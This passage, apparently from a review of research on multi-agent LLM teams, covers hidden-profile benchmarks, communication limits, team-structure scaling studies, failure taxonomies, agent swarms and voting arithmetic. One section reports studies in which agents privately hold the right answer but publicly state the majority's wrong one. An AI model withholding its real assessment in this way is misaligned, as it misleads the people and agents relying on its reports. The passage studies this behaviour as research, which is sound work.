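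The third intervention had two stages. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two facts relevant to the decision and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted. Nobody told the agents that their information differed.

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
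| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% | – |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% | – |

Forced disclosure nearly eliminated the failures, so the agents could use the facts once they had them and failed mainly because they didn't share them. However, adding a secretary, which can only report facts that someone has already mentioned, raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy by 54 points. This suggests that Gemini's agents were mentioning useful facts and then overlooking them.

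The gains may be smaller than they appear in the table, because the scores for ordinary discussion are strangely low. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 17.3% on these 18 tasks but 55.0% on the full benchmark. GPT-4.1 scored 3.7% on the 18 tasks and 32.1% on the benchmark's 58 four-agent tasks. The 18 tasks may be unusually hard, or the set-up may have differed. If the baseline were its score on the full benchmark, Gemini-2.5-Flash would gain about 18 points from the two-stage procedure instead of 55.

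The procedure also suits hidden-profile tasks particularly well because the early favourite is wrong by design, so asking for reasons against it directs the agents to the facts they need. Agent 2, for example, would have a reason to mention the dam as an argument against West City. In ordinary work the early favourite is often right, and the same request could lead a team to abandon a good decision, a risk that HiddenBench can't measure.

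Newer models still have the problem. In *Consilience*, published in August 2026, Babu, Kaur and colleagues reported HiddenBench results for 12 models with downloadable weights. When each agent had only some of the facts and the agents spoke in a fixed order, groups of DeepSeek-v4-Pro agents reached the right decision 43.1% of the time, compared with 95.4% when every agent had all the facts. The average for the 12 models after such discussions was about 26%.

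Babu and colleagues raised this average to 83% with a controller, a program that chooses after each message which agent speaks next and what to ask for. If the group is confident but has heard little new evidence, the controller prompts an agent to challenge the leading answer. If the discussion is repetitive, it prompts for a fact nobody has mentioned. It sends requests for evidence to the agent that has spoken least, assuming that agent is the most likely to have new information. When the researchers removed one type of request at a time, accuracy fell most without the type that draws in quiet agents, which fits the finding that disclosure is the main difficulty.

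The comparison may not be entirely fair. Nearly all the controller's scores are multiples of 1/45, while the scores for ordinary discussion are consistent with 195 runs, or three runs of all 65 tasks. The controller may therefore have been tested on only some of the tasks. It also tries the alternative requests before choosing one, which takes many extra calls to the model.

### Agents that withhold their disagreement

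An agent can also reach the right answer privately and then publicly endorse the wrong one. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens by collecting two answers from each agent in every round. One is the agent's statement to the group. The other is a reply to a separate query, in which the agent was told that nobody would see its answer.

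They describe a discussion with three rates. The withholding rate, c, is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway. The adoption rate, a, is how often such an agent also switches to that answer in private. The correction rate, γ, is how much more often disagreement moves agents from wrong to right than from right to wrong. When nearly everyone starts out wrong, the small group of agents with the right answer is multiplied each round by

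1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The term ca is the loss from agents that give in and change their minds. The term (1 − c)γ is the gain from agents that speak up. The correct minority grows only if the gain exceeds the loss, which requires c to be below

c\* = γ/(γ + a).

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the group can recover as long as agents withhold less than about 55% of their disagreements. If agents adopt the majority's answer more readily, with a = 0.9, the limit falls to 40%.

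Mansuri and colleagues estimated withholding rates for nine models on hidden-profile tasks. The further a team's withholding rate exceeded its own limit, the less the team gained from discussion. Withholding decreased when agents were instructed to answer honestly and increased when they were instructed to value cohesion.

Turning off reasoning made discussion more useful, even though reasoning usually improves a model's answers. Reasoning models withheld their disagreement less often, but they were quicker to adopt the majority's answer in private. They also tended to share evidence for their own answer and leave out evidence against it. This may be one reason models that do well alone can do badly in groups.

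The researchers also fixed the withholding rate in four models to test for a causal effect. Making every disagreeing agent state the majority's answer removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Making every agent state its private answer helped only GPT-4o-mini. The other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private, so withheld opinions can't be what limits their groups' performance. An agent that believes the wrong answer has no disagreement to voice, even if it is the only one that knows about the dam.

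### Trust, suspicion and lying scouts

Claude Mythos 5, a recent model, does much better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) tested groups of four agents on two-option hidden-profile decisions about matters such as hiring and property. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs. The other models tested scored 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected by chance. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time.

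With 400 runs per model, chance can't explain the lead. Anthropic concludes that performance rises with a model's intelligence, whereas Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its individual skill at solving tasks reliably predicted group results. The two sets of tasks differ in their number of options and scoring rules, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's results show one model far ahead of a cluster of weak ones, which is limited evidence for a steady trend.

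A second experiment tested the opposite danger, believing a source that lies. One agent, the listener, made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes to take. Its information came from four scouts, which were scripted programs, not language models. Each scout reported on part of the world, and the parts overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable, but a false report would eventually contradict honest ones.

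Anthropic compared the listener with two simple policies, one that trusts everyone and averages all the reports, and one that ignores the liar once its reports have contradicted those of two other scouts. As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models in the route task fell to about 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. In all four scenarios tested, newer models came closer to the best possible score than older ones.

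In both experiments, an agent receives one report that contradicts the others. In the hidden-profile task the report is true and the agent should act on it, but in the scout task it may be a lie that the agent should ignore. Suppose an agent accepts such reports with probability t, whatever their content or source. It then chooses correctly with probability t when the report is true and 1 − t when it is false. Raising t from 0.3 to 0.8 increases its accuracy on true reports from 30% to 80% but reduces its accuracy on false ones from 70% to 20%. If true and false reports are equally common, its overall accuracy is 50% for every value of t.

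A prompt that tells agents to be more trusting, or more sceptical, therefore reduces one failure but increases the other. To reduce both, an agent has to judge each report individually. One useful clue is whether a report conflicts with other agents' facts or only with their conclusion. The news about the dam conflicts with the other leaders' preference for West City, but not with anything they know. A scout that calls a route slow when two others have measured it as fast contradicts their facts. This clue doesn't help when a liar invents something that nobody else can check, and the agent then needs the source's track record or an independent test. Anthropic makes a similar point about human institutions, noting that courts discount testimony from interested parties but still protect a lone witness.

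Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so the two skills can improve together. Trust is also only part of the hidden-profile problem, because it doesn't help agents with facts that nobody has mentioned. In HiddenBench, agents trusted one another enough to choose correctly once the software had disclosed everything.

### When sharing more is not enough

Forcing agents to disclose their facts is easy when each has about eight short ones. In larger tasks, agents have to decide what to send, and an accurate message can still omit the crucial information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) distinguishes three faults: the message format loses the information, the sender picks the wrong facts, or the receiver misuses the right ones.

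Agents can lose information by sharing their conclusions instead of their evidence, even if they reason perfectly. Suppose one agent knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the shop delivered. If they exchange the types, they know whether the order was correct. If each instead reports its estimate of the probability of a match, both say 50% whatever they have seen, and neither learns anything. In a test on 60 orders with several specifications, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while forwarding the specifications gave 60. Teams that share only votes or confidence scores risk the same loss.

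The sender's choice of what to include matters when messages have to be short. In another test, one agent held a table of up to 64 service decisions, and the other knew which entry it needed. With a limit of 64 tokens, two Qwen3.5 models got 74 of 100 cases right when the first agent sent as much of the table as would fit, and all 100 when the second agent first said which entry it needed. A compressed version of the table worked just as well without the request, so asking first helps mainly when the full information won't fit. The method often failed with Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model, because it left out its request.

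An agent can make mistakes even when the message it receives is complete. Qwen3.5-27B answered 22 of 25 questions correctly from a compressed table of 1,024 entries, and all 25 when given eight times the allowance for reasoning.

*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured similar losses with real contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. Each problem had a set of facts that supported the right decision only when taken together. Across eight models and 12 collections of documents, spreading these facts over a team lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to a single agent. The rate fell by a further 19.9 points when each team member had to find its facts in the source documents.

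Short messages caused some of the loss. On two sets of legal problems, teams of GPT-5.5 agents succeeded 55.3% of the time with a 32-token message limit and 78.6% with a 128-token limit. Raising the limit to 256 brought no further gain.

Narrow questions were another cause. In some finance problems, one team member held all but one of the necessary facts, but the coordinator didn't know this and asked that member about only some of them. Teams whose members spoke in turn had a success rate 31.4 points higher than teams with a coordinator in these problems, and 17.8 points higher when the facts were evenly spread. To test this explanation, Park and colleagues replaced the coordinator's questions with a general invitation to contribute. With this change, the coordinator no longer did significantly worse when the facts were concentrated.

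But inviting everyone to contribute can also lead to worse decisions. In 44 tax problems, some team members had long source documents to read but none of the necessary facts. Deleting their messages, with everything else unchanged, raised the accuracy of the final decision from 21.2% to 68.9%. The necessary facts were in the discussion in both cases, so the extra messages must have obscured or contradicted them. In HiddenBench, every agent holds something the group needs, so the benchmark makes full disclosure look safer than it is.

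### Separating the effects of missing facts and discussion

A team may do worse than a single agent with all the facts because the facts are scattered or because of the discussion itself. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) separated these two causes. Agents planned menus or divided up jobs for a shared team reward. In the job tasks, each agent knew its own time and skills but only part of the team's common budget, so the agents had to add up the parts they knew to learn the total.

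Besides the ordinary teams, the researchers tested a single agent with all the facts and a team in which every member had all the facts. The table gives their scores on 60 job tasks as a percentage of the best possible reward. A plan that broke any limit scored zero.

| Model | Team, partial facts | One agent, all facts | Team, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
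| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

Comparing the two teams isolates the effect of partial information, which lowered scores by 5 to 34 points. Comparing the last two columns shows the effect of discussion when nothing is hidden, which was positive for all four models. Part of this benefit may come from extra attempts, because the single agent had only one round to decide.

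With GPT-4.1-mini, discussion seems to have helped the team more than the missing facts hurt it. The team's 9-point lead over the single agent could be chance, but when both could use a program that calculates the best plan, the team scored 68.0 and the single agent 44.8. In one canteen example, a single agent calculated that a set of jobs would take a worker 7 units of time when the worker had only 6, but assigned them anyway. In the team, the worker with the limit caught the error and rejected the plan.

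Teams also failed to make full use of good proposals. In the job tasks, the program's last proposal to GPT-5.1 teams was worth 96.7 on average, but the teams never adopted it exactly and scored 76.1. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' internal reasoning to make the comparison fair, so these scores probably understate what the models can do.

*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) controlled what agents could see of each other's work and varied message limits and group size, using four models and four tasks from research on human teamwork. One task was a hidden-profile decision among three agents. All the GPT-5.5 agents chose correctly and none of the Claude 4.6 Sonnet agents did. With messages limited to 15 words, adding advice from theories of collaboration reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6. Every score in this task is a multiple of one third, which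 fits a single discussion with three votes, so there is too little data to support a conclusion about any model.

Chen and colleagues varied what agents could see in two other tasks. In the map task, a guide described a route in words and a follower tried to draw it. When the guide could watch the drawing, accuracy rose from 52% to 98% for GPT-5.5, from 45% to 61% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and from 5% to 22% for Llama 4, but fell from 52% to 23% for Qwen3.6. In a trading game, a display of each player's money and progress raised the share of offers that GPT-5.5 agents accepted from 14% to 55%, but they ended with almost exactly the same amount of money.

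## When adding agents helps or harms, by team structure and task

Splitting the facts among agents usually lowers a team's success rate. Developers add agents so that several parts of the work can proceed at once and so that one agent can check another. But each agent then has only part of the history, the agents use tokens on messages, and the work passes through more handoffs, any of which can lose information. A single agent keeps everything it has read and done in one record. Whether a team performs better than a single agent depends heavily on the task.

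### How handoff errors compound

Suppose a job passes through 20 handoffs in a row and each one succeeds 98% of the time. If the failures are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the chance that all 20 succeed is

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67.

The team fails one job in three, although each step looks nearly perfect. With five handoffs, it would succeed 90% of the time.

Checking handoffs can keep a failure from spoiling the result. Suppose a verifier inspects every handoff and catches 90% of the errors, and the sender gets one more try after each catch. An error survives if the verifier misses it or the second try also fails, which happens in 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.02, or about 0.24%, of handoffs. All 20 handoffs then succeed about 95% of the time. If the verifier catches only half the errors, which is roughly what the verifiers in *TeamBench* caught, all 20 succeed about 81% of the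 time.

A reliable test of the finished job also helps. A team that can attempt the whole job up to three times, with a test that recognises a good result, succeeds 96% of the time, though it may need 60 handoffs instead of 20. The formula also doesn't hold when errors have a common cause. If one ambiguous sentence in the requirements causes all the failures, they occur together in the same few jobs, and the chance of a run without errors can be as high as 98%.

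### Gains on financial analysis and losses on crafting

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* is the broadest comparison of team structures. Kim and colleagues tested independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams against a single agent on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that ranged from GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic withdrew one of the models before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. The researchers gave every structure the same prompts and tools, and matched computing budgets at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

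The table shows average success rates for the single agent and two of the four team structures.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across web pages) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
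| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% |

Kim and colleagues report these differences as relative changes. The centralized teams' rise from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis is a gain of 80.8%, or 28 percentage points. The independent teams' fall from 56.8% to 17.0% on crafting is a loss of 70.0%, or 40 points. The relative change averaged −0.3% across all benchmarks and team structures, which hides large gains and losses like these.

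The transcripts suggest why the two tasks had such different results. A single agent made a diorite wall in PlanCraft in three steps. It looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid, and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to a second, and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work to do, and the other two produced messages that another agent had to read.

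Financial analysis is much easier to divide among agents. A single agent researching a merger ran one search after another and covered each source only briefly. In the centralized team, one agent studied regulation and news, another read the company's official filings, and a third assessed the effects on its operations. Each could start without waiting for the others' answers, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

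With a limited token budget, dividing a task unnecessarily also leaves fewer tokens for reasoning in each turn. Single agents took an average of 7.2 turns per task, centralized teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. At 4,800 tokens per attempt, that is about 670 tokens per turn for a single agent and 170 for a centralized team. But token use may have been less evenly matched than this calculation assumes. Kim and colleagues also report that centralized teams had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as single agents, although their success rates were almost the same (46.3% and 46.6%). Both results can be right only if the centralized teams used about three times as many tokens by some count.

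Larger teams need more turns, but team size alone is a poor predictor of how many. With three agents, independent teams averaged 11.4 turns and decentralized teams 26.1. In a separate test of teams with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

Team structure also affected which mistakes appeared in the transcripts. Single agents left out an important earlier fact in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 24% for independent teams and 8% for centralized teams, where the orchestrator combined everyone's work. Hybrid teams made the most coordination mistakes, such as misreading messages and giving conflicting assignments, at a rate of 12.4% compared with 1.8% for centralized teams. Fewer mistakes of these kinds didn't necessarily mean more solved tasks, since centralized teams succeeded no more often overall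 than single agents.

The poor results of independent teams are weak evidence about voting, because the final step in this study joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a majority. A team whose final step picked the best or most common answer could do much better.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule that would tell a developer when to use a team. They fitted a formula that predicts the success rate from 19 terms, including the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and the success rate of a single agent on the same benchmark. Two of the terms give the rule. If N stands for the number of agents (on a logarithmic scale) and P for the single agent's success rate, with both measured in standard deviations from their averages, these terms are

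0.040 N − 0.236 P × N.

Adding agents raises this sum when 0.040 − 0.236P is positive, so P must be below 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17. In ordinary units, this is a single-agent success rate of about 45%. A team should help only below this rate, because at higher rates the losses from coordination exceed what is left to gain.

The idea is plausible, but the statistical support for the number is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so its true value could be zero. Even with the other coefficient held fixed, values in that range would put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average success rate to 0.7 above it. The second coefficient is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing 19 terms at once, or after correcting for having data from only six benchmarks. The rule also ignores other terms in the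 formula that change as agents join.

The full formula predicts only moderately well. Its R² on held-out data is 0.373, which means it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations that weren't used to fit it. A much simpler formula that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little predictive power.

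The formula ranked structures better than it predicted scores. It picked the best structure in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice among five. But Kim and colleagues had already fitted the formula to other models' results on the same six benchmarks. When they left out a whole benchmark, they had difficulty predicting its success rates.

They also checked the threshold rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. In 15 of them, it correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. However, each success rate came from only 20 tasks and had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Yang and Shi (2026) simulated a test of this size in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*. Even when the simulation included a real decline in the value of teams, the rule was right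 only 74% of the time on average, and it got 15 out of 16 right in only 4% of simulations. The near-perfect score was therefore partly luck, whether or not the rule is true.

Luck also creates a false pattern when anyone compares a team's gain with the single agent's score, as in *TeamBench*'s results by difficulty. Yang and Shi show that the measured slope of the gain against that score tends towards

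λβ − (1 − λ),

where β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. With no true relationship and λ = 0.8, the slope is still −0.2.

### What "17.2-fold error amplification" measures

In their scaling study, Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, and 17.2 times that would be over 900%.

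The figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the transcripts. To compare failures on actual tasks, divide the team's failure rate by the single agent's. For independent teams this gives

(100 − 37.0)/(100 − 46.6) ≈ 1.18,

or about 18% more failures. Kim and colleagues give a general range of 1.1 to 1.3 for this ratio.

The transcript measure is also hard to interpret for independent teams, whose agents never exchange messages and so have little opportunity to fail at coordination. It didn't improve predictions of success rates either, once the formula included the other measurements. The task-level ratio is more useful to a developer choosing between structures.

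### Agents that serve customers

In all six benchmarks in the scaling study, an agent gets its task at the start and then works without talking to a user. In October 2026, Yang and Shi tested whether the 45% rule holds when an agent has to talk to a customer. They used τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with tasks from an airline, a shop and a telephone company. GPT-5.2 played the customer, who also had to change settings on a device in the telephone tasks.

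They compared a single agent with a centralized team based on the same model. In the team, an orchestrator planned the work and talked to the customer, a second agent looked up and changed records, and a third advised on company policy. Each system attempted 50 tasks three times. The single agent had no token limit, while the team could use up to four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's token use per conversation.

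The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and company and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 points across the 12 combinations used in the main analysis. The table shows six of the 13.

| Model and company | Single agent | Team | Team conversations that ran out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, telephone | 32.7% | 19.3% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telephone | 34.0% | 12.0% | 45% |
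| GPT-5-nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini, telephone | 77.3% | 66.0% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, shop | 80.0% | 25.3% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, telephone | 91.3% | 10.7% | 68% |

The first two rows are the most important test because they are the only ones where the single agent scored clearly below 45%. The rule predicts that a team should help there, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. The rule did predict the team's losses in all ten combinations where the single agent scored clearly above 45%, but the simpler advice to always use a single agent would also have been right in those cases.

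Conversations that hit the token limit accounted for about three quarters of the average loss across the 13 combinations. When Yang and Shi removed the limit, the Gemini team in the second row matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens. The GPT-5-nano team in the first row still scored 10 points below the single agent.

The team also did not clearly protect customers' records from mistaken changes, a benefit that might have justified its cost. The single agent made such changes in 55 of its 1,950 conversations and the team in 43 of its own, a difference that could be due to chance. The team more often failed to make a change that the customer needed.

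A design flaw limits how far these results apply to teams in general. The orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the records agent's tools, so it sometimes told the agent to use a tool that didn't exist or gave the wrong names for a tool's settings. Of the orders to change records, the agent carried out only 25% exactly as written, well short of the 90% standard Yang and Shi had set in advance. When Yang and Shi showed the orchestrator the descriptions in a small trial, this rose to 13 of 18 orders, but they didn't repeat the main experiment with the fix.

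To separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of extra planning, they also built a single agent that planned and reviewed each step within one record, under the same token limit as the team. On the telephone tasks, the single agent succeeded 36.0% of the time with Gemini, compared with 12.0% for the team, and 27.3% of the time with GPT-5-nano, compared with 19.3% for the team. The harm therefore came from dividing the work rather than from planning and review, although this comparison can't rule out that it came from hiding the tool descriptions from the planner.

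The results also depended on which model played the customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer in the airline tasks, the GPT-5-nano team beat the single agent by 10 points instead of tying. This was the study's only clear gain for a team, and it could be chance, given the many comparisons. When GPT-5.2 played the customer, a single agent did at least as well as a team at every level of ability, and usually much better.

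The results don't show whether teams become less useful as models improve, because the estimate of that trend is too uncertain. They also cover only one team design, while the earlier check of the rule used the best of four. But they fit the explanation from the crafting example. A customer reveals what is wrong one message at a time, so an orchestrator can't divide the job in advance, and every extra exchange between agents delays the next reply. How easily a task can be divided seems a better guide to whether a team will help than any fixed single-agent success rate. In the scaling study itself, decentralized teams scored slightly above the single-agent rate of 63% on office tasks, while centralized teams scored below the single-agent rate of 34% on command-line tasks.

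### What goes wrong inside failed teams

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) because developers can't tell from success rates what to repair. They closely read 150 records of runs and grouped the failures into 14 types. To test the definitions, three people independently labelled 15 records and reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The full collection has 1,642 records from seven systems, and according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a language model labelled them.

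The 14 types fall into three groups, each of which could affect the bug-fixing team.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example with the bug-fixing team |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent breaks the rules of its task or role, or doesn't know when to stop | The executor changes the order format although its brief forbids this |
| Misalignment between agents | Agents ignore each other, lose the thread or restart the conversation | The executor overlooks the verifier's objection |
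| Task verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check is wrong | The verifier approves a fix that fails for orders of exactly €50 |

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in an earlier version based on about 200 records, system design accounted for 42% of the failures, misalignment for 37% and verification for 21%. Most of the systems in the sample ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so the shares could be quite different for a current team. A count of failures also can't show that teamwork caused them, because a single agent can ignore its instructions or skip a test too.

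The classification also depends on how the systems share information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that agents in the original systems shared an orchestrator and workspace. When each agent keeps a private record instead, some of the 14 failure types no longer apply, such as losing the history of a shared conversation, and new ones appear, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs.

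In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) focused on what happens during discussion. They ran 7,300 debates on medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other subjects, using open-weight models such as Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-OSS-120B. They classified the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer, mostly using GPT-5.4-nano to assign the labels. As a check, people described the errors in 200 of the failed debates in their own words, and 93% of those errors fitted one of the detailed labels.

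Pitre and colleagues compared the failed debates with 500 that ended correctly. They found one or more types of error in 91% of the successful debates.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Premature agreement | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |
| Any failure to recover or correct | 37% | 94% |

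Individual mistakes were equally common in both groups, but the groups differed in whether the agents corrected them. The last row is less informative than it looks, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. The labelling may also have widened the gap, because the labelling prompt for successful debates did not include the outcome, while the labels for failed debates were based on summaries of what had gone wrong. The equal rates of faulty reasoning are more convincing, since this bias would probably have made them unequal.

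Discussion still did more good than harm overall. Averaged over six datasets, the initial majority answer was right in 39% of debates and the final one in 56%. The exception was ethical questions, where discussion turned 12% of debates from right to wrong and only 3% from wrong to right. A correct minority answer was also more likely to disappear (13.5% of debates) than to become the group's answer (5.8%).

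Enlarging a team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures on the same questions. Reasoning errors became rarer, but the larger groups suppressed correct minority answers more often. Adding a hierarchy made the agents switch back and forth less but didn't improve accuracy. In these debates, letting the agents look up evidence helped far more than either change, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that combine several facts.

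### Swarms that search and swarms that build

Some tasks divide so easily that agents barely need each other's work. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own machine, the same prompt, and access to a shared forum where they could coordinate and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code without communicating with each other.

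With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about one per 100,000), while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about one per 310,000). But about half of the swarm's flaws were outside the core directories where the separate agents had to search. Counting only flaws in the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token.

The swarm's advantage may therefore come from its freedom to choose where to look, not from communication. A fairer test would give the separate agents the same freedom. The two methods found mostly different flaws, with only 12 in common, so a developer could benefit from using both. The model also mattered, since a swarm of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

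Building one program together is much harder, because a change by one agent can break another's work. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to create a browser-based text fantasy game. Each swarm had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. One version of the prompt told the agents to form teams, another listed the teams to form, and a third made one agent chief executive. All three led to bad games with confusing screens, and the choice of prompt made little difference.

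The models did differ in how they worked together. To change the shared program, an agent submits a proposal called a pull request, which then has to be merged into the main version. With 80 agents, swarms of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them. Many conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them. The share of requests merged fell steeply for both models as the swarm grew.

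Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents often worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes. A high merge rate shows that agents can avoid blocking each other, but it doesn't measure the quality of their combined work, and the finished games were poor in every case.

### A thousand agents and a proof checker

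The largest success so far comes from a task where a computer can check every piece of the work. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Formalizing such a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check each logical step.

*Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that dozens of Claude agents formalized the theorem's proof in 11 days, with occasional directions from one researcher. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and used about six billion output tokens. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) reports that 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. The second team used a third as many output tokens, and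 its proof was a seventh as long.

The second team had one lead agent and 999 helpers. Martin and colleagues gave the team 60 statements to prove, consisting of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. The lead divided the work among the helpers, who recorded tasks, notes and finished results in a shared database. An automatic grader checked each proof that an agent submitted to the shared collection.

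Lean helped mainly by stopping errors from passing between agents. The September proof relied on 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of containing an undetected mistake, and any mistake would ruin the result, the whole proof would have only about a 5% chance of being sound. Lean rejects a faulty proof however confident its author is, so the agent has to try again before others can build on the result. Agents can also use a theorem without reading its proof, which avoids much of the communication that slowed the teams in the scaling study.

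The check also makes it possible to reuse good work from a team that fails. Anthropic's first attempts at the proof failed because the agents lost track of what was left to do, but those attempts still supplied about 7% of the finished proof, not counting routine code. In most software projects, someone would have to work out which parts of an abandoned attempt could be trusted before reusing any of it.

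But those early failures show that machine checking isn't enough by itself, since the agents already had Lean when they stopped working together effectively. The project recovered after they moved to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on others and shows what is ready to prove next. In the second project, the shared database took over tracking progress. Computing limits also mattered. When Martin and colleagues ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

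Lean accepts a valid proof even if the theorem's statement doesn't mean what its author intended. For the September proof, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the final statement matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library. For the second proof, people supplied the 60 statements and the definitions used in them, which removed much of the risk of proving the wrong theorem and also left the team with less planning to do.

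The second team used a newer model and different tools, and it started with 47 results from the first proof and the list of milestones. The difference between 11 days and 28.7 hours therefore doesn't measure the benefit of having more agents. Neither project tested a single agent or a smaller team on the same statements with the same number of tokens, so they can't establish how many agents the job required.

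## Why more agents do not always average out errors

Few tasks have a checker as strict as the Lean proof checker. Without one, a developer can give the same question to several agents and take the majority answer, but this cancels out mistakes only if the agents make different ones.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least three agents are, which has a probability of

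10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If 25 agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 98% of the time. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which holds when voters are right more than half the time and err independently. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) relates the theorem to machine-learning methods that combine many weak predictors. If the agents always err together, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single agent.

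Most groups fall between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If σ² is the variance of one agent's score, the variance of the average of n agents is

(σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

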